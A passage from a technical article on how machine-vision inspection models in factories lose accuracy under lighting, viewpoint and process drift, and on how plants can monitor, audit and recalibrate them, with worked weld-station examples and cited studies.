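With the original reference, the detector rejects almost half of production on day 15, when only 27 seams are dangerous. That rejection rate is unacceptable, and the obvious fix is to update the reference. When the reference is replaced every five days, the detector rejects about 40 parts on the day after each replacement and about 370 on the fifth day, just before the next one. Because this cycle repeats, the process looks stable, but by day 25 one part in seven has a dangerous seam and still ships.

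Here the images and the defect rate have both changed, but the 1.70 mm limit has not. The rising score is a sign of both drift and a real fault, and analysing the score alone cannot separate them. The plant has to measure the width in millimetres and replace the nozzle at a set value, such as 1.90 mm. It should not let recent production alone define what is normal.

Jourdan found this kind of change in a milling process, where machine parts had aged between experimental runs and the data had shifted with them. In a pigment factory, the data routinely varied strongly from one production batch to the next. Both cases used sensor signals rather than inspection images, but a camera station faces the same difficulty, since a shift in the data can mean a worn machine in one plant and normal variation in another.

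### Measured losses under new light and new viewpoints

Researchers usually measure the effect of changed images by changing the imaging conditions deliberately. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) presents more than 8,000 images for eight inspection tasks, including transparent and overlapping objects, with some of the test images taken under altered light. *From Benchmarks to Reality* (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used the dataset to compare anomaly detectors. The detectors trained only on images of good parts under regular light. The organisers tested them on one set of images taken under the same light, and on a second set that showed the same scenes under conditions drawn at random from four to six per product. These conditions include underexposure, overexposure and additional light sources, according to *SuperAD*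 (2025), a paper on one of the entries.

The organisers used an F1 score for individual pixels, so a detector scores well only if it marks the defective area and little else.

| Detector | F1, regular light | F1, mixed light | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSFlow | 21.8% | 9.0% | 59% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4% | 8.0% | 48% |
| Reverse distillation | 18.1% | 16.7% | 8% |
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% | 8% |
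| Best competition entry | 53.8% | 51.4% | 4% |

The mixed set still contains some images under regular light, so the loss under changed light alone is probably larger. A small relative loss can also be misleading. PatchCore, which compares each patch of an image with a store of patches from good parts, lost only 8% because its score was very low to begin with. *Robust AD* (Pemula, Zhang and Dabeer, 2025) proposes an "average relative drop" as a practical measure of robustness, but a plant that uses it should always check the absolute score too.

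The other well-known test uses aero-engine blades. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (*Industrial Anomaly Detection with Domain Shift*, 2023) trained detectors on 521 images of good blades and tested them under unchanged conditions, with a new background, under new light and from camera positions that mirrored the original ones. Wang, Chen and colleagues (*Robust Online Aero-Engine Blade Defect Detection via Dual-Alignment Test-Time Adaptation*, 2026) later adapted these photographs for models, such as RT-DETR, that train on labelled defects and draw a box around each defect they find.

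| Model | Trained on | Unchanged | New background | New light | New viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | Good blades | 75.2 | 74.1 | 74.6 | 60.1 |
| Reverse distillation | Good blades | 82.4 | 84.3 | 85.5 | 71.9 |
| NSA | Good blades with artificial defects | 66.5 | 48.8 | 55.5 | 55.9 |
| RT-DETR | Labelled defects | 89.8 | 84.2 | 68.3 | 79.7 |

The three anomaly detectors are scored by AUROC, in per cent. RT-DETR is scored by mean average precision, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds and defect types. Because the metrics differ, scores are comparable only within a row.

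Changed light barely affected PatchCore and reverse distillation, which both rely on networks pretrained on large general image collections, but a new viewpoint lowered their scores by 10 to 15 points. Light was the most damaging change for all seven box-drawing models that Wang and colleagues tested without adaptation, and it lowered RT-DETR's score by 21.5 points. They did not vary the images during training, which probably made the losses larger. Because the two groups of models ranked the changes differently on photographs from the same collection, a plant has to test its own model to learn whether light or viewpoint matters more.

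AUROC also understates the harm from new light. It compares good and defective parts photographed under the same conditions, so it doesn't change if all scores rise or fall together. For the weld station it is 0.999 whether all scores rise, fall or stay the same, although escapes vary between 0.5 and 6 a day. Zhang and colleagues found that the scores of good areas rose under changed conditions, which leads to false rejects at a fixed threshold. But two detectors trained on artificial defects, one of them NSA, tended to miss smaller flaws instead, so a plant can't assume that a change in the images will only make its station stricter.

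Some researchers simulate the changes instead, which is much cheaper. In *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues (2025) added noise, blur, shadows, colour changes and distorted perspective to images from three datasets. PatchCore's AUROC fell from 91.6% to 74.4%, and reverse distillation's from 90.7% to 48.6%, slightly worse than guessing. In their tests, the staged changes in the blade photographs lowered the same two detectors' scores by only 1.6 and 3.7 points. The products differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but the size of the gap suggests that simulated changes are a poor guide to real ones. Pemula and colleagues make the same criticism and staged their own changes for that reason.

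### From staged tests to real lines

A staged test measures how much a model's performance drops when conditions change by a certain amount, but not how often or how quickly they change on a production line. Researchers change the lighting in one step, whereas an LED lamp fades over years. Manufacturers commonly rate an LED by the time it takes to fall to 70% of its original output, typically 50,000 hours. That is almost six years of continuous use, or a loss of about 5% a year. A slow change gives the plant more time to react but is easier to overlook.

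Staged tests also leave out most other causes of drift, such as worn tools, new steel and revised acceptance limits, because the parts stay the same. Their results may also be too optimistic, because according to *ISP-AD* most public datasets were made under nearly ideal imaging conditions and lead people to overestimate how well the methods will work in a factory.

There is little evidence from working plants. Wang and colleagues also collected images of blades from different production batches at real inspection sites. They trained a model on one batch and tested it on two others, using a method that adapts the model to new images as they arrive. Adaptation improved average precision by 2.8%, compared with 13.7% under staged light. This suggests that the batches differed less than the staged conditions did, but the gain measures only how much precision the method recovered, and the full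 loss may have been larger.

*Process Integrated Computer Vision for Real-Time Failure Prediction in Steel Rolling Mill* (Kurrey, Pujari and Gupta, 2025) describes a camera system that monitored machinery and hot steel bars, rather than finished parts, for six months. The paper reports an average precision of 94.2% and a false alarm rate of 2.8%, but both figures cover the whole period, so we can't tell from them whether the system was worse in the sixth month than in the first. The 28,000 labelled frames, taken at ten a second, would amount to only 47 minutes of continuous video. Kurrey and colleagues tested by cross-validation, repeatedly training on nine tenths of the data and testing on the rest. Unless they kept each month's frames together, the models had already trained on frames from the same period as the test.

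A plant can get a more relevant answer by testing its own station. Engineers could dim the lamp by 10%, 20% and 30%, tilt the camera by a degree or two, and rerun the 299 validation defects after each change. If the station catches every defect at 20% dimming but misses some at 30%, the plant knows to replace the lamp by the time it has dimmed 20%. In its letter to Amneal, the FDA similarly asks firms to study additional particle inspection methods under different machine settings, container sizes and defect types.

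### Keeping the image constant

The cheapest countermeasures act before the image reaches the model. An opaque enclosure keeps out sunlight and light from passing forklifts. Where an enclosure won't fit, a strobe, a lamp that flashes briefly and very brightly, removes much of the effect of outside light. Suppose a 5-millisecond exposure records 200 grey levels from the lamp and up to 20 from a window. A flash ten times as bright records the same 200 levels in half a millisecond, during which the window adds at most 2. The shorter exposure also reduces motion blur, from 2.5 mm to 0.25 mm for a part moving at half a metre per second.

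Engineers can also lock the exposure time and other camera settings so they don't change from part to part. Kurrey and colleagues controlled the exposure to cope with harsh light in the rolling mill, but they did not test the system without this control. A locked camera does not compensate for a fading lamp, so the images gradually get darker and someone has to watch for this.

A reference target, such as a small grey tile at the edge of every image, makes drift in image brightness easy to see. If the tile measured 200 at validation and measures 180 today, the lamp, lens and camera together have lost 10%, regardless of changes in the product. A technician then has to find out which of them caused the drop. The tile can also get dirty, so the plant should keep a clean spare for comparison.

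Light is rarely even across the whole image, and flat-field correction compensates for this. Engineers take a "dark" image with the lens covered and a "flat" image of a uniform grey plate, and the software then corrects each pixel:

corrected = m × (raw − dark) / (flat − dark)

Here m is the average of (flat − dark) over the image, say 150. Suppose the plate measures 200 in the centre and 100 in a corner after the dark image is subtracted. A part with an even surface measures 160 in the centre and 80 in the corner, and the correction turns both into 120. If the lamp later fades by 10%, both values fall to 108, so engineers have to take a new flat image from time to time. The correction also amplifies noise in dark corners, and it can't restore information that the camera never captured. For example, if one of two low-angle lamps fails, the shadow that made a scratch visible disappears.

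### Varied training images and recalibration

Engineers can also make the model less sensitive to the changes that remain. They usually train it on images with varied brightness, contrast and colour, some real and some altered in software. In the competition, the five valid entries lost 4% to 12% under mixed light, compared with up to 59% for older detectors. The organisers attribute the smaller losses to the heavy use of varied training images. But the entries also used larger pretrained networks and better post-processing, so the results don't isolate the effect of the training images. The organisers also warn that such methods must become more efficient to keep up with a production line.

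Varying the training images can make a detector miss defects, because the model learns to ignore whatever varies. A detector trained on many dark images of good welds will ignore darkness, and it may then accept a scorched weld. Engineers should therefore vary only what can change at the station, such as lamp brightness, and only within the range they expect.

Recalibration adjusts the system to new conditions after installation. Han, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, propose a method that needs no more than eight images of good parts from the new batch and leaves the model's parameters alone:

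1. A pretrained network divides each image into patches and describes each patch with a list of numbers, its features.
2. For each patch position, the software calculates the average features μ of the good parts and the directions in which those parts differ from one another. Eight images give at most seven such directions, which form the columns of a matrix V.
3. The software removes these differences from the features f of every later image: corrected f = f − V Vᵀ (f − μ).
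4. If the detector compares parts with stored training images, the software corrects those in the same way. The detector then scores parts as before.

In an invented example, a patch has only two features, brightness and edge strength. The training parts measured (20, 3), and three good parts from the new batch measure (6, 3), (10, 3) and (14, 3). The new parts differ only in brightness, so the method sets the brightness of every part, including the training parts, to the new parts' average of 10. A good part at (17, 3) then matches the training parts exactly. A scratch at (12, 8) still stands out because of its edge strength, but a dark stain at (2, 3) becomes (10, 3), the same as a good part.

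Han and colleagues tested the method on MVTec AD 2 and the blade photographs, where it raised the AUROC of seven detectors by an average of 13.8 percentage points. On two datasets without staged changes, the effect ranged from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 1.8. In a comparison using three detectors on the datasets with staged changes, *SPARC* gained 12.9 points, while simpler corrections that used the same eight images gained 1.8 or lost 0.5. The gain therefore comes from the method and not just from the fresh images.

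The test conditions were favourable, since the calibration images came from the same pool as the test images. When Han and colleagues removed all other pictures of the calibration scenes, the gains shrank but stayed positive for most of the affected detectors. PatchCore also gained 14.8 points on MVTec AD 2 but only 2.2 on the blades. One likely reason is that the method requires parts to appear in the same position in every image, and the blades do not. Another is that it removes only differences between the calibration images. The light in the MVTec AD 2 test images varies from picture to picture, so the method can remove that variation. A lamp that has faded evenly darkens all eight calibration images by the same amount, which the method does not correct. It is therefore better suited to flickering or uneven light than to slow ageing, where replacing the lamp is simpler.

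The same property means that if the worn nozzle makes all eight seams equally narrow, the offset remains and the detector can still flag them. If their widths differ, the method treats seam width as a nuisance and removes it, so a dangerously narrow seam may pass. Someone has to measure the eight calibration parts with a gauge and confirm that a difference is harmless before the software is trained to ignore it.

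## Monitoring a model when the true defects are unknown

During validation, engineers know which parts are defective. Once the station is running, they can find this out only for rejected parts, because hardly anyone rechecks the accepted ones. The plant can count its false rejects and the defects it catches, but not its escapes, the defective parts it accepts. *Monitoring & Retraining of AI in Production* (2026), a guideline from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, notes that most work on AI for quality control stops after development and release, which is when this problem begins.

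### A fall in detection that barely shows

Suppose a film of dust lowers the weld station's probability of detection from 98% to 90%, while good welds look the same as before.

| Per day | POD 98% | POD 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Bad welds caught | 98 | 90 |
| Escapes | 2 | 10 |
| False rejects | 199 | 199 |
| Total in the reject bin | 297 | 289 |

If a station that receives 100 bad welds a day starts catching 90 of them instead of 98, escapes rise fivefold, and so do expected injuries. The daily reject count falls by eight, but it also varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 17. The plant would have to average the count over about 41 days before a drop of eight exceeded three standard deviations of that average. By then, about 330 additional bad welds would have left the plant. If the process also began to make 109 bad welds a day, the station would catch 98 of them, as before, and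 the count would not drop at all.

Customer complaints come too late to help, because a bad weld may hold for years. The seven ARC airbag inflators that burst on American roads did so over 14 years.

### Auditing accepted parts

The direct remedy is to re-examine some accepted parts with a better method, such as X-ray. If the weld plant X-rays 200 random accepted parts a day and catches every bad weld among them, it will find one escape about every 49 days before the fall and about every 10 days after it. If the X-ray catches only 80% of bad welds, the intervals lengthen to 62 and 12 days.

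One find is weak evidence that a station has degraded, because a healthy station also has an almost 50% chance of producing at least one in 30 days. The plant could instead investigate after four finds in 60 working days. A healthy station would trigger that rule 3.5% of the time and the degraded one 86% of the time. But in those 60 days the degraded station ships about 480 more bad welds than the healthy one would.

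Auditors can find escapes faster by checking more of the accepted welds that scored just below the threshold, where escapes are most likely. In the bell-curve model, about 1,140 accepted welds a day score within 0.83 standard deviations below the threshold, and after the fall they include eight of the ten escapes. If the auditors take 150 welds from this group and 50 from the other 18,570, they find an escape about every four days before the fall and about one a day after it, for the same effort.

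This sample no longer represents production, so the plant has to weight what it finds. *PinSieve* (2026), which describes a system for screening content quality, deals with the same problem. Reviewers there label most flagged items but see the passed ones only through audits. The remedy is to count each audited item 1/q times, where q is the chance that the auditors would pick it. If the weld plant examines all its rejects, the estimate is

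miss rate ≈ W / (W + defects caught), where W = sum of 1/q over the escapes found

Over 20 days after the fall, the auditors would find about 22 escapes near the threshold. They examine 150 of the 1,140 welds there, so each escape counts 7.6 times and W = 167. The station catches 1,800 bad welds in that time, so the estimated miss rate is 167 / (167 + 1,800) = 8.5%, close to the true 10%. If the auditors also find one escape in the other group, it counts 371 times and the estimate rises to 23%.

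*PinSieve* limits the largest weights to keep such estimates steady. For a safety-critical defect, this reduces the influence of the most worrying finds, because a bad weld that scores well below the threshold may be a kind of defect the model can't recognise. Such defects are also the hardest to find by audit. If a cracked nozzle spatters four welds a day and the model scores them all as clearly good, the 50 audits outside the threshold group will find one about every 93 days.

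*An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) addresses changes confined to one part of the data, and criticises earlier methods for needing every label or sampling uniformly. A simple version at the weld plant would audit more welds after a nozzle change, or on the machine with the newest coil of steel.

### Challenge parts

A challenge part is a part with a known defect that the plant deliberately runs through the station. Challenge parts solve the problem that defects are rare, because each one tests the catch rate, whereas fewer than one in a thousand audited parts does, even after the catch rate has fallen.

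Suppose the weld plant runs 30 challenge parts in each shift and raises an alarm if the station misses three or more. With a POD of 98%, the binomial formula gives a 2% chance of an alarm in each shift. If the POD falls to 90%, the chance rises to 59% per shift, and to 93% for at least one alarm in three consecutive shifts. The plant would usually discover the fall within a day, but while the POD was still 98% it would have a false alarm about every 15 days.

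These figures assume 30 fresh defects each time. In practice, plants are likely to reuse the same parts, and a frozen model gives nearly the same score to the same part in every shift. Suppose that after the fall the station consistently misses one kind of defect that makes up 10% of the total. The 59% is then the chance that the set included at least three such parts when the plant assembled it. In the other 41% of cases, the alarm never goes off while the plant uses that set.

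A reused set needs a stricter rule. If the station always catches all 30 parts when it is healthy, the plant can investigate the first time it misses a part and misses it again after reloading. The chance that the set contains at least one newly missed defect is 92%. Repeating the test does not reduce the 8% chance that it contains none, so the plant should replace part of the set regularly.

Reused challenge parts also pick up scratches and dirt, which can make the model more likely to reject them for the wrong reason. If their images get into the training data, the model may recognise the part instead of the defect. Most importantly, their steel and welds come from past production, so they can reveal a change in the lamp, camera or model but not a change in how newly made parts look.

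Recording scores gives more information than counting misses. In the bell-curve model, a fall in POD from 98% to 90% means that the average score of defective welds drops by 0.77 standard deviations. The average score of 30 fresh challenge parts varies by only 1/√30 = 0.18 standard deviations. An alarm set three times that far below the usual average would sound in about 89% of degraded shifts and about one healthy shift in 740. This works when all defect scores fall together, but if the model starts missing only one kind of defect, the average may hardly change.

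*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), which covers automated laboratories, recommends mixing reference samples with routine ones, fixing the alarm rule beforehand and, after an alarm, quarantining everything since the last valid check. The weld plant should quarantine several shifts of parts, not just those made since the last shift without an alarm, because a degraded station passes one shift's test 41% of the time and two in a row 17% of the time. The plant must also be able to remove its challenge parts from the line. At a POD of 90%, the station accepts nine of the 90 challenge parts it receives each day, and shipping those nine with the good welds would nearly double the number of escapes.

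### Control charts and false alarms

Control charts, which Walter Shewhart introduced about a century ago, plot a measurement over time between limits that trigger action when crossed. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) describes one common chart that plots the averages of samples to reveal a shift in a process, and a second that plots their range or standard deviation to reveal a change in its spread. The process counts as in control if every point lies within the limits and the points form no obvious pattern.

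Engineers usually put the limits three standard deviations from the average. For batches of N parts, this means the standard deviation of the batch average, which is σ/√N if the parts are independent. A chart with only an upper limit then gives a false alarm on 0.135% of points. A weld plant that plots one point for every 50 welds produces 400 points a day, so it gets a false alarm about every two days. With batches of 1,000 it gets one about every 37 days, but has to wait more than an hour for each point.

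*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30-day monitoring cycles with five common drift detectors, using census data on income. The population stability index, which compares how old and new data divide among a set of ranges, raised frequent false alarms with fewer than about 200 samples and became steadier with more. The paper warns that engineers who receive too many alerts start to ignore them or switch them off. Tabular income data are very different from weld images, but engineers would react the same way in a factory.

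### Drift scores for images

A drift score condenses the thousands of pixels in each image, or in each group of images, into a single number that can be charted. The number grows as the images depart from a reference set, which should come from a period when the station demonstrably worked.

Some methods compare a group of new images with a reference set. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for instance, finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions for one feature at a time. If 50% of the reference images and 70% of today's are darker than a certain grey level, the gap is at least 0.20. With 50 new images and a large reference set, a gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 0.19. With 20,000 new images, a gap of 0.01 is enough. The test therefore misses moderate changes in small groups and reports trivial ones in a full day's production.

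Other methods score each image separately, so the station can act before the part ships, but they are generally weaker than tests on groups of images. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained networks on one collection of aerial photographs and tested three software packages for detecting shift on photographs from other collections. Tests on groups of 16, 32 or 64 images generally detected the change more often as the groups grew, and one did well even with 16. Six single-image scores separated new images from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.77. To flag 95% of the new images, they would also have flagged 83% to 88% of the familiar ones. Aerial scenes vary much more than welds, so single-image scores can do better on a production line, as the next case shows.

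### The Osram weld system

The lighting manufacturer Osram uses a drift score on a halogen headlamp line in Herbrechtingen, Germany. *VMLC* (Mascha, 2023) describes the method, and the doctoral thesis *Operating visual machine learning systems in a manufacturing environment* (Mascha, 2026) adds the history. The camera looks through a pinhole in the lamp's socket at a laser weld between an electrode and a contact fin. Reflections made the original hand-written rules so unreliable that their developer called the system "basically a random number generator".

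Mascha trained a replacement classifier on 5,000 images from three days of production. It scored close to 100% in validation but deteriorated quickly in a trial alongside the old system. After a month, welds with two beads of metal appeared, and the classifier got them wrong because its training images showed only single beads. The weld's position in the image also shifted, and the classifier tended to accept images too blurred or overexposed to judge. People's idea of an acceptable weld changed too, so Mascha had to relabel some acceptable welds as defective and some defective welds as acceptable.

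The monitoring system that followed works like this:

1. An autoencoder, which shares its first layers with the classifier, rebuilds each image. The rebuilding error, based on SSIM, is the drift score d.
2. Before release, the software calculates d for known images and sets two limits. The control limit is the average of d plus three standard deviations of the batch averages. The per-image limit is the value below which 97% of single images fall.
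3. If a new image exceeds the per-image limit, the system discards the classifier's verdict. An expert labels the image, and the system saves it for training.
4. If the average d of the latest batch exceeds the control limit, the system asks for a repair, such as realigning the camera.
5. If alarms return too soon after a repair, or enough saved images have accumulated, the system asks for retraining, after which it calculates both limits again.

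The control limit is meant to catch gradual changes that affect every image, and the per-image limit is meant to catch single strange images. The drawback of the per-image limit is that, by design, it sets aside about 3% of ordinary parts. At the weld plant this would be 600 welds a day, twice as many as the station now rejects.

Mascha tested the control limit on about 7,350 weld images in batches of 50. To simulate drift, software shifted and rotated the images by random amounts that changed over time, and each "repair" reset the shift and rotation to zero. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good welds accepted and the share of bad welds caught.

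| Policy | Repairs | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 0.635 |
| Repairs at fixed intervals | 4 | 0.849 |
| Repairs when the drift score exceeds its limit | 4 | 0.962 |
| Repairs at fixed intervals | 14 | 0.930 |
| Repairs when the classifier's own confidence drops | 14 | 0.962 |
| Repair after every batch | 147 | 0.965 |
| No drift at all | – | 0.971 |

Four repairs timed by the drift score were more effective than 14 scheduled ones. Using the classifier's confidence to time repairs worked equally well but took 14 repairs, and operators would soon lose patience with that on a line where each repair may stop production. However, only one control limit was tested for each score, and a looser limit on confidence might have led to fewer repairs.

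With the drift score and four repairs, the classifier missed 7.5% of bad welds, about a third more than the 5.6% it missed without drift. With no action, it missed 46%. Balanced accuracy makes the loss that remains after repairs look small. The simulation also assumed that every repair worked perfectly, which makes the results optimistic. A real technician may not find the cause and might, for example, realign the camera when the lens is dirty.

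Mascha also tested the per-image limit on real changes, mixing in about 7,500 images from another camera with different lighting and positioning. The drift score correctly identified 97.3% of images as familiar or unfamiliar, compared with 80.8% for the classifier's confidence. Setting aside the unfamiliar images raised balanced accuracy from 0.796 to 0.938.

The system has run in production for more than a year. Mascha reports that retraining cut misclassifications by "multiple orders of magnitude" and that the chart has triggered no unnecessary actions, but gives no escape counts. A chart may rarely alarm because the line is stable or because the score is insensitive.

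The 2026 thesis, which Mascha defended in late 2025, evaluates the same system in more depth. It recommends that future versions replace the rebuilding error with a Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's compact code lies from the codes of known images while allowing for their normal spread. *Deep Vision in Smart Manufacturing* (2026) proposes a general framework that combines AI with statistical methods to monitor product quality from images and diagnose faults. This framework monitors the manufacturing process, whereas the Osram chart monitors the inspection model. If a plant charts its process using the model's own verdicts and the model stops recognising a defect, the chart will wrongly show production improving.

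### Image drift without lost performance

A high drift score does not prove that a model is failing. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested this on a medical model that looks for tumours in tissue images. They compared three hospitals that used the same scanner as the reference with two that used other scanners.

| | Hospital 4 | Hospital 5 |
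|---|---|---|
| Image drift, two common measures | about 25 times the normal variation | about 25 times |
| Image drift, Mahalanobis distance | about 130 times | about 270 times |
| Change in the model's AUROC | −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.05 |

The model's performance fell sharply at one hospital and improved slightly at the other, where the images had changed as much or more. A drift score measures how much the images have changed, but not whether the change makes defects harder to recognise. The loss also depends on the model. In Almansour and Tonguz's experiment, the same change of photographs lowered one network's accuracy by 14 percentage points and another's by only seven.

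A change with no practical meaning can still be statistically significant. *Supervising The Supervisor* (Banf and Steinhagen, 2022) compared a classifier's internal features for its training images with those for new images of the same surface type. In all five experiments, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave p-values below 0.00002. Networks tend to represent images they were trained on differently from new ones, so a plant should build its reference from images kept out of training.

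For this reason, *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a harmful shift by its effect, as one that raises the model's expected loss too far above its original level. Measuring that effect without labels is the difficulty. Guan and Zhou propose using the model's confidence:

confidence index = 2 × average of |p − 0.5|

The model's probability that an image shows a tumour is p. An image with p = 0.95 contributes 0.90 to the index, and one with p = 0.53 contributes 0.06. The index fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at the hospital where the model got worse and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 at the other. The same pattern appeared in all 20 groups of images from each hospital, but the evidence comes from only two hospitals.

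Mascha's thesis compares drift scores on weld images under 200 random amounts of artificial drift. It measures how well each score tracked the size of the drift and how well it identified the cases in which the classifier had become less accurate. On the second measure, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Score | Correlation with the size of the drift | Detecting lost accuracy (AUROC) |
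|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding error, as in the Osram system | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Mahalanobis distance on the autoencoder's code | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Classifier's uncertainty | 0.36 | 0.86 |

The rebuilding error measures drift fairly well but is a weak sign of lost accuracy, and the reverse is true of the classifier's uncertainty. The results varied considerably between training runs (by 0.18 for the first AUROC and 0.13 for the last), so the ranking is uncertain. The uncertainty score also jumps between extremes, which makes it hard to set a sensible limit and probably explains the extra repairs in the earlier test. A plant can chart both measures, since they respond to different things.

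Monitoring confidence would also work less well in a factory than in Guan and Zhou's data, where half the images showed tumours. At the weld plant, one part in 200 is bad. If the model's average confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.60 on bad welds and stayed the same on good ones, the overall average would fall by only about 0.002.

### Lost performance without image drift

It is more dangerous to make the opposite inference, that a station is safe because its drift chart shows no change. In the earlier example, a customer starts using a part in a way that makes a 0.5 mm gap dangerous, and escapes rise by 135 a day although the images stay the same. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that engineers look for changes in the images by comparing images, but look for changes in the relation between an image and its true label by comparing prediction errors. Measuring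 those errors requires true labels, which come from audits or challenge parts.

New and rare defects barely affect an average. If a chart plots the average of d over batches of 200 images, and one image shows a weld with a previously unseen kind of damage, its d would have to be 3 × √200 ≈ 42 standard deviations above normal to push the batch average past the control limit on its own. Detecting such a defect therefore requires a limit on single images.

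Banf and Steinhagen tested a check on accepted parts only. They trained classifiers on pairs of steel surface types, labelling one "good" and the other "defective", and then ran them on four types that were not in the training data. The classifiers scored at least 99% on the familiar types but accepted 36% to 82% of the images of new ones.

The check uses an isolation forest. The software repeatedly splits the images at random by their internal features and counts the splits it takes to separate one image from the rest. Unusual images end up alone quickly. The score is

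S = 2^(−h/c)

where h is the average number of splits for this image and c is the number expected for an ordinary one. With 256 images per tree, c is about 10.2, so an image isolated after five splits scores 0.71 and one isolated after ten scores 0.51. Banf and Steinhagen set the alarm 3.5 median absolute deviations (a measure of spread that outliers hardly affect) from the median of the good training images. It flagged on average 95% of the wrongly accepted images, ranging from 77% to 100% between pairs.

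That is encouraging, but the dataset contains no defect-free steel, so the test had to treat one defect type as "good". The other types look very different from it, whereas a new defect on a real line may be a faint mark on an otherwise normal part. The method also worked poorly when the classifier's last internal layer had eight units instead of 1,024, although this barely changed the classifier's accuracy.

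A drift score can improve as inspection gets worse. The Osram chart has only an upper limit, because a low d means that an image closely resembles the training data. But a dusty lens blurs fine detail, and an autoencoder usually reconstructs smooth images more accurately, so d could fall while the station misses more fine gaps. Adding a lower limit would take little work.

Some methods try to estimate performance itself from unlabelled images. The simplest adds up the defect probabilities the model gave to all accepted parts. If the 19,703 welds accepted in a day have an average probability of 0.01%, the estimate is two escapes a day. If the model starts missing more defects but its probabilities don't change, the estimate stays at two even if the true figure rises to ten. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, note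 that networks tend to be overconfident and that class imbalance often makes this worse. Their tool, MOVAL, corrects the confidence separately for each class before it estimates accuracy, F1 and other measures, and they report that its estimates are better than those of earlier methods.

The correction helps only if it still holds after the change. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) reviews such methods and lists the assumptions behind each, for example that the model's confidence is still accurate on the new data, or that only some features have changed. Every method needs an assumption of this kind, and unlabelled images alone can't confirm it. The estimates can therefore help decide when to audit more, but they can't replace an audit.

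### False rejects as an early warning

A rise in false rejects may be the earliest warning that a model is getting worse. ENIQ argues that a model given data that its training didn't cover will both miss more flaws and make more false calls, and that the false calls will show first because there are far more opportunities to make them. It advises inspection firms to watch the false-call rate closely, although qualification usually focuses more on missed flaws.

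The weld example supports this when the change affects all images. If extra camera noise makes both bell curves 10% wider, false rejects rise from 199 to about 343 a day, and escapes rise from 2 to about 3. The increase in rejects is more than eight times their normal daily scatter, so the plant notices it on the first day, long before any audit could detect one additional escape.

The argument applies best to anomaly detectors, since they flag anything unfamiliar as a possible defect. *Renormaly* (2026) describes how changes in light, background, viewpoint or camera settings make good parts look different from what the detector learned as normal, which causes false alarms.

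Classifiers can also fail by accepting defective parts. Mascha argues in a thesis that a classifier forced to guess tends to choose the class with the most varied examples, which in factory data is usually the good class. The blurred welds that the Osram classifier accepted fit this explanation, as do the new steel defects in Banf and Steinhagen's test. Such failures add no false rejects. In the dusty-lens example at the start of this section, false rejects stay at 199 while escapes rise to ten.

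A fall in rejects deserves the same attention as a rise, because a change that lowers all the model's defect scores can halve the number of rejects while tripling the number of defective parts that pass inspection. A control chart of the reject rate with a lower limit would flag the fall on the first day.

The plant learns more from its reject bin if someone sorts the good parts from the bad and charts them separately. The number of bad welds caught varies by about ten a day, less than total rejects do, so a 14-day average is enough to show the fall from 98 to 90, whereas the total needs 41 days. The chart still doesn't show whether the station is missing more bad welds or the process is making fewer. Challenge parts can help distinguish the two, because the plant knows how many defects it put in.

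## Recalibration, retraining and control of changes

When an alarm or an audit shows that a station is missing more defects, the plant can repair the optics, move the threshold, refresh the set of reference good parts, fine-tune the model, retrain it or replace it. Fine-tuning continues the existing model's training on a small amount of new data. Retraining starts again on both old and new data, and replacement brings in a different kind of model. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), a framework for handling drift, also counts alerting a person and returning to an earlier version as separate responses, and cites interviews showing that practitioners already do both.

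| Response | Suits | What it can break | What to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the optics | Dust, ageing lamp, moved camera | The repaired image may differ from the one at validation | Reference target and challenge parts |
| Move the threshold | All scores have shifted by a similar amount | The balance of escapes and false rejects | Both rates at the new threshold, for each defect type |
| Refresh the reference parts | Good parts now look different | The detector may start to accept faults | The same, plus archived parts close to the safety limit |
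| Fine-tune | Familiar defects look slightly different | Performance on older products and defects | All archived defects, plus fresh ones |
| Retrain | New defect type or new definition of "defect" | Any earlier decision | The full defect test |
| Replace | The model can't learn the defect | Everything, including the timing of verdicts | The whole station |

Repair should come first because it restores the conditions under which engineers validated the station, while the other responses adapt the software to a fault. Suppose dust on the lens has cut the weld station's catch rate from 98% to 90%. Lowering the threshold can restore the 98%, but in the bell-curve model it raises false rejects from 199 to about 1,200 a day. Wiping the lens restores the 98% catch rate and brings false rejects back to 199 a day.

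A threshold change can also outlast its cause. If an ageing lamp raises all scores by half a standard deviation, an engineer may raise the threshold by the same amount, which returns both error rates to normal. Months later a technician fits a new lamp and the scores drop back. With the threshold still raised, the station misses six bad welds a day instead of two and rejects fewer parts than usual.

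Sometimes a plant has to change an inspection station even though neither the station nor the parts are faulty. Control Design's *How to solve the SKU changeover bottleneck with a self-learning vision system*, by a scientist at the vision vendor Elementary ML, describes integrators who have to return to retune thresholds because a supplier has changed a surface finish within its specification.

### A model that labels its own training images

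Continuous training regularly updates a model with recent images from the line, but getting labels for those images is difficult. In *Trimming the Risk*, Abbassi, Ben Braiek and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can use its own predictions as labels if software first filters out the unreliable ones.

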